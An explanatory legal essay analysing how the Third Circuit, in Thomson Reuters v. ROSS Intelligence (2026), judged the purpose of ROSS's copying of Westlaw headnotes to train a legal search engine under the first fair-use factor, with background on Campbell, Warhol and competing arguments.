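# How the Third Circuit judged the purpose of ROSS's copying in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence

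## What did ROSS copy, and what does the first fair-use factor ask?

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that American lawyers pay to search for court decisions. Westlaw's editors place headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, above each judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, sold a rival AI search engine that it had trained on documents whose writers had worked from those headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

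Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors listed in section 107 of the Copyright Act, the first of which is the purpose and character of the use. ROSS lost on that factor even though its customers never saw a headnote. Whether it should have lost depends a good deal on how Westlaw's headnotes were used to build ROSS's product.

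### Westlaw and its headnotes

Nobody owns the text of an American court opinion. The Supreme Court settled that in *Banks v. Manchester* in 1888, and anyone may reprint the opinions, sell them or build a search engine over them. Westlaw's editors add their own material to the opinions, including headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves described the editors' rules in the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). A headnote gives one point of law, in 800 characters or fewer where possible. The editor should generally keep to the court's language, but the headnote has to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion. Clicking a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

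Each headnote also carries a number from the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics. Clicking the number brings up a list of cases that make the same point, as Judge Stephanos Bibas explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), the earlier of his two main rulings in the trial court. A headnote summarizes a point of law and links it to a passage that supports it, and such pairs are well suited to training a machine to match legal questions with answers. Thomson Reuters itself used its headnotes this way to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function inside Westlaw.

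The parties disputed from the start how much of a headnote is the editor's own work. ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025) called the headnotes verbatim or close-to-verbatim quotations from opinions, which nobody can own. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) answered that editors decide how many headnotes a case deserves, what goes into each and how to word it, and that Lexis, the other big legal database, writes different ones for the same cases. Both descriptions are partly right, since some headnotes closely follow the court's sentences and others recast them.

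### What ROSS built

Three University of Toronto students founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition in 2014. They wanted to build a search engine that would take a question in plain English, without the keywords and logical operators that legal databases had long required, and return passages from judicial opinions that answered it. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search. Its AI was non-generative, meaning it retrieved and ranked existing text and wrote none of its own.

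A search ran in two stages. An ordinary keyword search first pulled candidate passages from the bank. A trained model then ranked them from best answer to worst, and the user received the list within milliseconds. The second stage was the hard part because, to rank passages well, the model needed examples of legal questions paired with better and worse answers. ROSS had the opinions but no such examples.

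ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal-services company with access to Westlaw, to produce the examples, and LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global. The two companies wrote about 25,000 training memos (called "Bulk Memos" in the court papers), each with one legal question and four to six passages from opinions. ROSS Intelligence put the price at $1,000,000, or about $40 a memo, for about 50,000 pages of work.

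ROSS's advertisements compared its product with Westlaw. Its executives hoped the product would serve as a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms did switch.

### From a headnote to a ranked list

The contractors worked through the Key Number System topic by topic. One of their guides, which Thomson Reuters reproduced in its brief, used forgery as an example. A single heading under that topic had 293 headnotes, so it would yield 293 memos. Under another guide, the memo writer was to find a headnote and "make the statement a question". In its example, the headnote was that under Nevada law a person's acts may show that he has abandoned property, and the question was whether they may.

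In his second ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025), Bibas pointed out that the guide also told the lawyers not to simply copy and paste. ROSS argued in the trial court that lawyers drafted the questions, though headnotes influenced them. For a time, LegalEase also used a bot that scraped text.

The headnotes and memo questions in the case are under seal, so Bibas had to make up an example for his opinion. The table below shows another made-up example, including a complete memo.

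| Part | Invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in a court's opinion | "Having taken the March payment in full knowledge of the sublet, the plaintiff cannot now be heard to say that the sublet ended the lease." | The judge; free for anyone to copy |
| Westlaw headnote | A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waives the right to evict for that breach. | Westlaw's editor |
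| Memo question | Does a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waive the right to evict for that breach? | The contractor, from the headnote |
| "Great" passage | The passage in the first row | Usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote |
| "Good" passage | A statement in another opinion that taking rent generally excuses known defaults | The contractor's research |
| "Topical" passage | A discussion of the notice a landlord must give before eviction | The contractor's research |
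| "Irrelevant" passage | A ruling on the deadline for an appeal | The contractor's research |

The question here shares nearly all its words with the headnote and hardly any with the opinion. The top answer also partly reflects Westlaw's work, since the passages that contractors graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had already linked to the headnote, as Montgomery-Reeves noted from the record. The contractors produced the rest of the memo, and ROSS Intelligence stressed that the grades reflected the judgment of LegalEase's lawyers.

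ROSS's engineers then turned the memos into numbers. They removed common words such as "is" and "of", which interfere with the computation, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". For each pairing of a question with a passage, they computed twenty-seven "features", which are numbers that describe the question, the passage or the relation between them. The simplest kind of feature is a count of shared words, but it cannot distinguish a dog that chased a cat from a cat that chased a dog (an example from ROSS's brief), so ROSS added features meant to capture how the words relate. The engineers also gave each passage a label from 0 to 3 to represent its grade.

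ROSS used the features and labels to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking program. LambdaMART builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' mistakes in ordering the passages. The resulting formula uses the features of a new question and a new passage to compute a score, and the scores determine the order of the list. ROSS's counsel told the trial court that the company used 80 per cent of the memos for training and the rest to check the results.

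According to ROSS Intelligence, the finished model held none of the text of the memos. Even if that is correct, ROSS made many copies while building it. It stored the memos on a server, loaded them into its machine-learning system, sent them to another server, put more copies on employees' computers and copied parts of them into another document for labelling. Copyright gives an owner control over reproduction itself, so each of these counts as copying even if no customer ever sees it. Lawyers use the term "intermediate copying" for copying done while making a product, where the copied material does not appear in what users receive.

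### The lawsuit and the 2,243 headnotes

Thomson Reuters sued in the federal district court in Delaware in May 2020. In September 2023 Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, ruled that a jury would have to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use was fair. He then called off the trial planned for August 2024 and invited new briefs. On 11 February 2025 he reversed himself and gave Thomson Reuters summary judgment (judgment without a trial, because no important fact is in real dispute) on 2,243 headnotes and on fair use. Because the legal questions were new and hard, he let ROSS appeal before the rest of the case had finished (an interlocutory appeal), and the Third Circuit agreed on 17 June 2025 to hear it, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* reported. In April 2026 the Third Circuit ordered both sides to brief the effect of *UpCodes*, a copyright decision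 it had issued earlier that month (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). Three judges heard argument on 11 June 2026 and affirmed Bibas's 2025 ruling on 29 September.

Thomson Reuters had accused ROSS of copying 21,787 headnotes. The smaller figure of 2,243 began with an analysis by ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She paired every memo question with the headnote most like it, and every headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion, and scored both pairings for similarity from one to five. In 3,384 instances, the question closely matched the headnote, but the headnote was not a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. The parties disagreed about whether copyright still covered 554 of these, and removing them leaves 2,830.

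In 2023 Bibas would not decide the case on that batch. He held that Thomson Reuters had failed to identify 1,623 of the headnotes properly and that the evidence on another 1,019 conflicted. ROSS had raised no specific objection to the last 188, but a jury would still have to find that they were original. By 2025 he had changed his mind about whether the 1,623 were properly identified, and he had compared the questions, headnotes and opinions himself, one by one. He ruled on 2,243 headnotes because he thought the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. That left 587 from the batch for trial, along with everything else Thomson Reuters had alleged, such as the use of the Key Number System and of 500 annotated opinions that LegalEase had sent to ROSS.

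The figure of 2,243 is therefore a minimum, and those headnotes are not a representative sample. The method selected headnotes that departed from the judge's wording and that the memo writer had followed closely. ROSS's complaint that Westlaw was trying to own the law is weakest for these headnotes. Bibas expressly did not grant summary judgment on headnotes that repeat an opinion word for word. On appeal, ROSS accepted that its contractors had copied Westlaw headnotes and that it was responsible for their actions, so only originality and fair use remained in dispute.

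The Third Circuit held that the headnotes are original because the undisputed evidence showed the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. It did not rule on the originality of the Key Number System, which ROSS did not challenge in its briefs.

### The four factors

Fair use comes into play only once there is copying of protected material to excuse. The statute names some typical purposes, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then tells courts to consider:

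1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets stronger protection than a directory);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

As the defendant, ROSS has the burden of proving fair use. Courts weigh the four factors rather than count them, so a defendant who wins two can win or lose the case. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important, and Bibas gave the most weight to the first and fourth, following a well-known appellate decision about Google's book-scanning project.

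### How *Campbell* and *Warhol* built the test for purpose

The phrase "purpose and character" is vague on its own, and its present meaning comes mostly from two Supreme Court decisions, one about a song and the other about a portrait.

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew, which sold a great many copies. A lower court had more or less presumed that a commercial use is unfair, but the Supreme Court rejected that presumption. It asked whether a new work merely replaces the original or adds something, with a further purpose or a different character. It called works that add something in this way "transformative", a term from a 1990 article by the judge Pierre Leval. The Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

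In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court also considered why the copier needed this particular work. A parody has to evoke the song it mocks for people to get the joke. A satirist who borrows a famous tune to mock something else has a weaker claim, and someone who borrows only to avoid the work of writing something new has an even weaker one. For some years, lower courts paid less attention to this part of the opinion and tended to ask whether the new work had a new meaning or message. When it did, the defendant usually won the first factor.

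*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) pulled back from that. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984 a magazine licensed the photograph for Warhol to work from, for a single use, but Warhol made a series of portraits. After Prince died in 2016, the foundation that manages Warhol's work licensed a different portrait from the series to the magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning. The Court ruled against it 7–2 because the photograph and the portrait, as the foundation had used it, were both pictures of Prince for a magazine to print with a story about him, and the foundation had charged for its picture.

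The Court refused to let new meaning settle the question because copyright owners control derivative works, such as the film of a novel. The statute defines these works to include any form in which someone may "transform" the original. Nearly every film adaptation adds meaning, so if new meaning were enough for fair use, owners would have very little control over adaptations.

After *Warhol* a court looks at three things under the first factor, and they bear on one another.

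The simplest consideration is commerciality, which is whether the user stands to profit from the material without paying the usual price for it. Commercial use counts against the user but is not decisive.

Difference in purpose is a matter of degree. Before *Warhol* in 2023, judges often wrote as though a use was either transformative or not. Under *Warhol*, they ask how much the purpose or character of the use differs from the original's, then weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. A small difference may favor the user but not be enough to outweigh commercial use.

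The remaining element is an independent justification for the copying. If the original and the new use have the same or highly similar purposes, and the new use is commercial, the factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the user has some other reason for copying. The usual reason is that the copying was reasonably necessary to achieve a new purpose, as with parody. The Court contrasted Warhol's soup cans with his portrait of Prince. Warhol reproduced a label designed to sell soup in order to comment on consumer culture, which would hardly have worked with a label nobody recognised. The foundation had no similar need for Goldsmith's photograph in particular when it used the portrait of Prince.

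ROSS admitted that its use was commercial. Its justification for copying was also weak from the start because, according to Thomson Reuters, it had admitted that it could have developed its questions and answers without copying from Westlaw, and the record describes headnotes as "an easy way" to frame questions. That sounds rather like the borrower in *Campbell* who copies to avoid effort, though ROSS could reply that it paid a million dollars for the memos and that most of the work in them was new.

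It is harder to judge how much ROSS Intelligence's purpose differed from that of the headnotes. ROSS said it copied to train a new kind of search engine, one that had to turn human language into numbers before it could rank anything. Thomson Reuters said the purpose was to help researchers find the law, which is also what headnotes are for. Both descriptions are true of the same conduct, and *Warhol* gives only limited help in choosing between them. Under *Warhol*, courts examine the specific use that the copyright owner challenges. But the copied image in that case went straight to the magazine's readers, so the copying and the finished product served the same purpose, whereas ROSS used its copies only in development and did not pass them on to users.

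## How did the court weigh the first factor?

The Third Circuit judged ROSS's copying by what the finished product did. ROSS's search engine helped people find the law, as Westlaw's headnotes do, so the panel treated the two purposes as nearly the same. ROSS also sold its product in competition with Westlaw, and the panel saw no good reason for it to copy headnotes in particular. The first factor therefore favoured Thomson Reuters.

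ROSS, by contrast, had called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative" in its opening brief, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reported. The oral argument in Philadelphia on 11 June 2026 gave some sign that the judges disagreed. Judges L. Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove spent much of their questioning on the first and fourth factors, according to LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, thought this could mean that the judges were willing to address AI training directly rather than decide the appeal on whether the headnotes were copyrightable. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, detected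 real scepticism among the judges that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use.

### "No more than an ordinary copyright case"

ROSS argued that future innovation in AI depended on a finding of fair use, according to World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* (2026). Montgomery-Reeves rejected that account on the opinion's second page, writing that the case seemed to be about the future of legal AI but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS's use of them was fair.

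"Ordinary" here describes the method. She observed that copyright disputes often involve new technology and that the Third Circuit regularly applies existing principles to it. Her example was the court's 1986 decision in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, about a computer program for running dental laboratories. Courts were then still working out how much of a program copyright covers, and the judges in *Whelan* reasoned from older cases about books and plays. Under the same approach, a company that copies headnotes to train a model faces the same questions as a publisher that copies them to write a textbook: what the copying was for, whether it was commercial, and whether the copier needed this material. Processing the headnotes by machine neither exempts the company nor counts against it.

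The label does not mean the case was easy. Bibas reached opposite results in 2023 and 2025. The statute that allowed the early appeal also requires "substantial ground for difference of opinion" on the legal question, so he and the Third Circuit had both accepted that reasonable judges could disagree. World IP Review objected to the label for a different reason: plaintiffs and judges in other copyright disputes may reuse the court's framing of fair use. That is probably right, but it does not contradict Montgomery-Reeves, because a court can set an important precedent by applying old rules, particularly when no other appeals court has applied them to the same kind of conduct.

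### The evidence of competition

There was little doubt that the use was commercial, since ROSS charged for its product and admitted the point. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS also "did not hide its intention" to compete with Westlaw. She cited its advertisements, its executives' hopes of replacing Westlaw, the law firms that switched to ROSS, and its prices, which were "in line with" Westlaw's.

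The advertisements and prices show that ROSS was after the same customers and much the same money. The executives' hopes are evidence of intent, which helps to show what the copying was for, though it would add little if the only issue were whether ROSS wanted to make a profit. The firms that switched show that those hopes were realistic, because at least some buyers regarded the products as alternatives. Montgomery-Reeves did not say how many firms switched. ROSS did not have long to win customers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that ROSS closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

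Competition is relevant to the first factor as well as the fourth, which deals with the market. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a use with the same purpose as the original is more likely to take its place, so evidence that a product was meant as a market substitute also helps show its purpose.

ROSS's difficulty was that it sought to profit by competing with Westlaw. If it had used the same headnotes to train a program that marked law students' case summaries, and had sold that program to universities, the use would have been just as commercial. But no law firm would have cancelled Westlaw because of it, and a court would have had more trouble describing ROSS's purpose as the same as Westlaw's.

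Westlaw sells a whole research service, including the opinions themselves and the means to search them, and ROSS's users read passages from opinions, so a firm that switched to ROSS was not necessarily replacing the headnotes. That limits the evidence, but it matters less for the first factor, because the panel was comparing the purposes of the headnotes and the search engine, and a firm choosing between the two services was choosing between two ways of finding law.

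### The comparison of purposes

Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform that does the same. In Brinsa's account of the opinion, the court therefore concluded that both uses had the same ultimate purpose. "Ultimate purpose" here means what the finished product is for, not what the copying does during training.

The comparison is not exact, because a lawyer on Westlaw reads the headnote and follows it to the case, while nobody at a law firm read ROSS's copies, which only helped to train the ranking program. ROSS's argument depended on this difference.

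In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judge acknowledged that training was "an intermediate step" that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But she cited undisputed evidence that ROSS had trained the program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform". The panel judged the purpose of the training by the product it was used to make.

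As a rough parallel, suppose a tutoring company photocopies a rival's practice questions and uses them to train its tutors. Its pupils never see the questions, but the company still copied them to sell the same service as its rival. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, using the questions only to train tutors would not give the copying much of a new purpose.

The court concluded, in a line Brinsa quotes, that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Like the earlier "arguably", this phrase is hedged. The panel allowed that someone could argue that training made the use slightly transformative, without finding so itself, and found that ROSS would lose the factor either way. In 2025, Bibas had found that the use was not transformative. The panel's wording is slightly more favorable to ROSS, though it left the result unchanged, and it fits *Warhol*, which treats transformative use as a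 matter of degree.

The panel's focus on the product also let it decide the factor without a jury. In 2023 Bibas had thought that the answer might depend on whether ROSS's program had used the headnotes only to learn patterns of language or to reproduce the drafting work of Westlaw's editors. The parties disputed that fact, so a jury would have had to decide it. The panel did not need to resolve the dispute, because ROSS trained the program for its legal-research platform either way. Nobody disputed the facts that mattered, which were what the platform did and whom ROSS sold it to.

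The gap between "spectacularly" and "minimally" comes mostly from the choice of which purposes to compare. Reading a headnote is far from computing statistics from it, but one legal-research service is very close in purpose to another. Critics of the decision dispute this choice of comparison.

### Commercial use and a small difference

Neither ROSS's commercial use nor the similarity of its purpose would have been enough by itself. Many commercial uses are fair, including 2 Live Crew's parody, and even a small difference in purpose counts somewhat toward fair use. But under *Warhol*, the first factor usually weighs against a copier whose use is commercial and has a highly similar purpose, unless the copier has some other justification.

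The opinion's opening follows that rule closely. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". The phrase "highly similar" comes from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Warhol*. Because both conditions were met, ROSS needed a reason for copying these particular works.

ROSS copied the headnotes for convenience. The contractors could have written their questions from the opinions, which were free to copy, but the headnotes made the job easier. Brinsa quotes the court's answer: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

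The invented landlord example shows what work the headnotes saved the contractors. The judge in that example had written about a March payment and a sublet. A contractor who read only the opinion would have had to work out the general point, that accepting rent can waive the right to evict, and then turn it into a question. The headnote already stated that point and linked to the passage that supplied the "great" answer. The contractor still had to find the weaker passages for the training memo, but the hardest part of the legal drafting was done.

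Any competent lawyer could have read the opinions and written questions about them without Westlaw, and the resulting pairs would probably have trained the model about as well. Writing the questions from scratch would have cost more. ROSS paid roughly $40 for each memo, so if the price had doubled, the whole set would have cost about $2 million. That is a lot for a start-up, but saving that kind of effort does little to justify copying under *Campbell*.

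If the price difference is large enough, the cheaper method must become the only practical one. Had the alternative cost a hundred times as much, ROSS could have argued that no newcomer would ever pay for it, so the headnotes were necessary in practice. The quoted sentence contrasts ease with necessity but doesn't specify the price at which one becomes the other. No threshold was needed here because, according to Thomson Reuters, ROSS admitted that it could have managed without Westlaw.

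### What might have changed the result

To justify its copying better, ROSS would have had to explain why it needed headnotes. A different company might copy Westlaw's headnotes, train a program to compare each one with the opinion below it, and sell law firms a report on how often the editors get the law wrong. This company would be as commercial as ROSS, but its purpose would be to assess the headnotes, which it could not do without copying them. That would put it much closer to the parodist in *Campbell*. Thomson Reuters might dislike the report, but the report would not replace the headnotes.

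Evidence that ROSS had a technical need to copy could also have helped it. ROSS might have shown that a ranking model trained on questions drawn from opinions did not work, and that something in the headnotes was needed to make it work. The software cases ROSS relied on involved such a need, because the programmers had to copy to reach parts of a program that copyright does not protect.

Evidence of a technical need might still not have been enough. *Warhol* refers to copying that is reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose, and the panel thought ROSS had hardly any new purpose. If a company needs its rival's material to build a competing product, that shows the material is valuable, which is as much a reason to pay for it as to take it. A technical need would have answered the court's remark about ease, but not its finding that both companies were helping the same people find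 the same law.

Removing the commercial element would have had a less certain effect. If a university had trained the same search engine on the same headnotes and given it away, the court would have had no commercial use to weigh against the slight difference in purpose. But the purposes would have been just as similar, and a free product can draw customers from Westlaw at least as easily as one that costs the same. *Warhol*'s warning about highly similar purposes expressly refers to commercial uses, so a court could more easily find for the university, but the Third Circuit's comparison would not require it to.

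### The good-faith footnote

In a footnote, the panel also considered ROSS's conduct. Brinsa lists three episodes from that footnote. ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the login of one of its investors, a law firm, after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice when asking about opening an account. Another used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor.

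Judges have long disagreed about whether a copier's bad faith matters to fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court counted it against a magazine that it had knowingly used a purloined manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over copied software code, the Court doubted that bad faith has any role. That doubt is understandable, because fair use depends largely on what a use contributes and how much it harms the copyright owner, and the copier's bad faith changes neither. The opposing view is that fair use began as a doctrine of fairness, so a court may reasonably ask whether the person claiming it acted fairly.

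The Third Circuit did not choose between these views. In Brinsa's paraphrase, the court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against ROSS. The rest of the court's reasoning does not depend on that remark. A company that had acted in good faith but hired the same contractors to copy the same headnotes for the same product would have faced the same comparison of purposes and the same objection about ease.

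The episodes are also only loosely connected to the copying in the appeal, because ROSS got the headnotes through LegalEase, which had its own access to Westlaw. The episodes do show that ROSS's staff knew Westlaw did not want a competitor using its database. ROSS's earlier request for a licence is a separate matter, and the refusal should not count against ROSS. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that a copier whose use is otherwise fair needs no permission, and that asking for it may be a good-faith effort to avoid a lawsuit.

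Besides suing for infringement, Thomson Reuters could complain about broken terms through its claim against ROSS for tortious interference with contract, which means wrongly causing someone else to break an agreement. That claim was not part of the appeal, which covered only the two copyright questions that Bibas had sent to the panel.

### What the panel held

The panel held that Thomson Reuters' materials are copyrightable and, in Montgomery-Reeves' words, that "ROSS's use was not fair". On fair use, the order it affirmed covers 2,243 headnotes, copied to train one non-generative search engine that ROSS sold in competition with Westlaw. Later Third Circuit panels and the trial courts below them must follow the holding and the reasoning needed to reach it, but not comments that the result did not depend on.

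The first-factor finding is part of the panel's reasoning rather than a separate holding, because the panel had to decide fair use as a whole and the first factor is one of four it considers. But a lower court could hardly treat the finding as a passing comment. The opinion's opening paragraphs give two reasons for the result on fair use, direct competition and a highly similar purpose, and both belong at least partly to the first factor. If a company copied a competitor's editorial work to train a competing product when free material was available for the same job, a trial judge in the circuit will find it very hard to rule for the company on this factor.

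The concession about training is weaker authority because the panel allowed only that the intermediate step "arguably" made a slight difference. Parties in later cases cannot cite the opinion as a ruling that training is transformative in itself, or that it never is. The good-faith footnote likewise does not change the law on that subject.

Describing the case as "ordinary" does not decide anything by itself, though it suggests that trial judges should not wait for a special body of AI copyright law. It also does not mean that the panel treated all AI alike. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say that this was not a generative AI case. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) quotes Bibas's equally careful statement in 2025 that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Neither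 court held that copying for AI training is always unfair, or that it becomes unfair whenever the developer hopes to make money.

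## Should purpose be judged by the training step or by the finished product?

ROSS and Thomson Reuters agreed on most of what happened to the headnotes but disagreed about how to describe it. A contractor turned headnotes into questions so that a program could learn to rank passages. ROSS wanted the program for its search engine, and it wanted the search engine because lawyers would pay to find cases with it. Each of these purposes explains why ROSS copied the headnotes, and the result on the first fair use factor depends heavily on which one a court uses.

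| ROSS's purpose | What headnotes do, at the same level | Likely result on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| To teach a model which passages answer a question | Tell a reader what a case decided | The purposes look different, which favours ROSS even though it wanted a profit |
| To build a legal search engine | Form part of a legal search service | Depends on how new ROSS's kind of search was |
| To help lawyers find law | Help lawyers find law | The purposes match, which favours Thomson Reuters |

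The panel's "highly similar purpose" belongs in the last row, but the Copyright Act doesn't require a court to stop at that level of generality. A judge could go narrower than the first row and say that ROSS copied to turn words into numbers, but that is true of nearly everything anyone does to a text with a computer. A judge could also go broader than the last row and say that ROSS and Westlaw both sell information to professionals, but then every legal publisher has the same purpose. At either extreme the comparison is useless because it always gives the same result.

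A narrow description of the purpose does not always help the copier, either. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files. Texaco called this research, which is one of the purposes the statute names. The Second Circuit focused on the photocopying itself and ruled against Texaco, concluding that the company was collecting extra copies of articles it could have paid for.

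### ROSS's argument for the training step

Lawyers read a headnote to learn what a case decided, but ROSS's engineers did not care what any particular headnote said, as long as they had enough questions with graded answers. ROSS argued in its opening brief that it had used the headnotes as "raw data" and that their wording was "fundamentally fungible" for training. On this view, the model learned how questions relate to answers, which nobody owns, and any other well-written questions would have worked as well.

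ROSS also said that Bibas had misread *Warhol* in 2025 by looking at the "broad purpose and character" of the use, and it listed three differences between the cases. Headnotes are functional, unlike Goldsmith's creative photograph. ROSS turned legal memos into "a machine-readable language", whereas the photograph and Warhol's portrait both accompanied magazine articles. ROSS's copying also removed a barrier to entry, while Warhol's kept Goldsmith out of a market.

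Only the second difference is very relevant to purpose. A work's creativity matters mainly under the second fair use factor. The barrier to entry seems to have been mostly the cost of getting lawyers to write questions, which ROSS could have paid without using Westlaw.

ROSS has a better point when it notes that the Supreme Court in *Warhol* was protecting the owner's right to control derivative works. A formula for ranking passages does not adapt a headnote the way a film adapts a novel, so a ruling for ROSS would not have threatened that right in the same way.

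The best authority for a narrower description is probably *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 software case. Google had copied lines of code partly for the same reason Sun Microsystems had written them, to let programmers call up ready-made functions. The Supreme Court looked at Google's purpose in more specific terms. It reasoned that a copied program nearly always does what the original did, so hardly any copying of software could be fair if the analysis stopped at that shared purpose. Similarly, almost anyone who copies a legal research aid will help somebody find law, so describing the purpose as helping people find law may be too broad to separate fair copying from unfair copying.

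But when the Supreme Court got more specific in *Google v. Oracle*, it said Google wanted to build a smartphone platform on which programmers could use skills they already had. That is a closer description of the product, not of an intermediate step in Google's engineering. The case therefore supports the second row of the table better than the first.

Nearly a dozen friend-of-the-court briefs supported ROSS on appeal, according to Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Tushnet (2025), in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, announced one arguing that training is fair use, written with fellow law professors Edward Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman. Sag had earlier called Bibas's finding that ROSS's use was not transformative "puzzling", because Bibas acknowledged under the third factor that ROSS's system did not reproduce the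 headnotes in its output.

Bibas's analysis of the third factor is in some tension with his view of ROSS's purpose, but probably doesn't contradict it. Under the third factor, he asked how much of Westlaw's work reached the public. A search engine can serve the same purpose as a rival without reproducing any of its text.

In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the nonprofit Authors Alliance accused the panel of doing "a disservice to fair use" and of getting merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence when there are hardly any other ways to express its idea. It concerns whether the headnotes are protected at all, but it also affects how one sees ROSS's purpose. If the law on accepting late rent can only be put in one or two ways, a contractor who copies the headnote is mostly copying the law, and it's easier to believe that ROSS wanted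 the law rather than the editor's wording. That argument is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the appeal, which all differed noticeably from the judge's own words.

### The argument for the finished product

Thomson Reuters responded to ROSS by pointing to the search engine's purpose. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* says the company argued that ROSS's purpose was identical to Westlaw's because both helped researchers find relevant law. Thomson Reuters's supporters argued for a general rule that the first factor favours the owner when a company trains an AI system to do the same job as the original work.

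Those supporters came from well beyond legal publishing. The docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists briefs from five film studios, including Disney and Warner Bros., as well as news publishers, the American National Standards Institute and the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners. RELX, which owns Lexis, also filed one. Lexis competes with Thomson Reuters, but a start-up could copy Lexis's headnotes just as easily.

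The main reason to judge purpose by the finished product is that the training step looks much the same in every case. Any company that trains a model converts works into numbers and adjusts the model to fit them. If that alone counted as a new purpose, the first fair use factor would no longer distinguish between AI developers, and even a company that copied a rival's whole database to train a replacement for it would win on transformative use.

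The Supreme Court also said in *Warhol* that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Suppose a linguist ran ROSS's training memos through the same software to study how legal English has changed since 1950. The copying and much of the computation would be the same as ROSS's, but few people would say the two had the same purpose, because they wanted the results for different uses.

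A company that copies works by machine can still win when a court judges purpose by the finished product. ROSS cited *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which the Fourth Circuit ruled for a company that stored students' essays, unaltered, to check later essays for plagiarism. The company won on the question of purpose because students write essays to show what they have learned, and the company used them to detect plagiarism. A court that looked only at the finished service would reach the same result.

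ROSS also relied on *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, two June 2025 decisions in which California trial judges called AI training "highly transformative" or "spectacularly" so. But both judges considered what the finished model was for, and those models resembled the copied works much less than ROSS's product did. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria contrasted books, which people read for pleasure or instruction, with a language model that can translate, edit and do many other things. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup emphasised that Anthropic had trained its models to create something different and not to replace the books.

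ROSS itself relied on its finished product when that helped its argument. Its brief said ROSS had moved legal research "beyond keyword search to semantic understanding", and that its engine searched case law directly, without relying on editorial content. Both claims describe the finished search engine, and would be irrelevant if only the training step counted.

These claims are reasonable, since a lawyer in 2015 who was used to joining keywords with "and" and "or" would have noticed the difference. But a better way of doing something doesn't necessarily serve a different purpose. Electric drills and hand drills work differently, but people buy both to make holes. To win at this level, ROSS needed to show that its engine let lawyers do something they couldn't do with headnotes and Westlaw's search, not just do the same thing faster or in plainer English.

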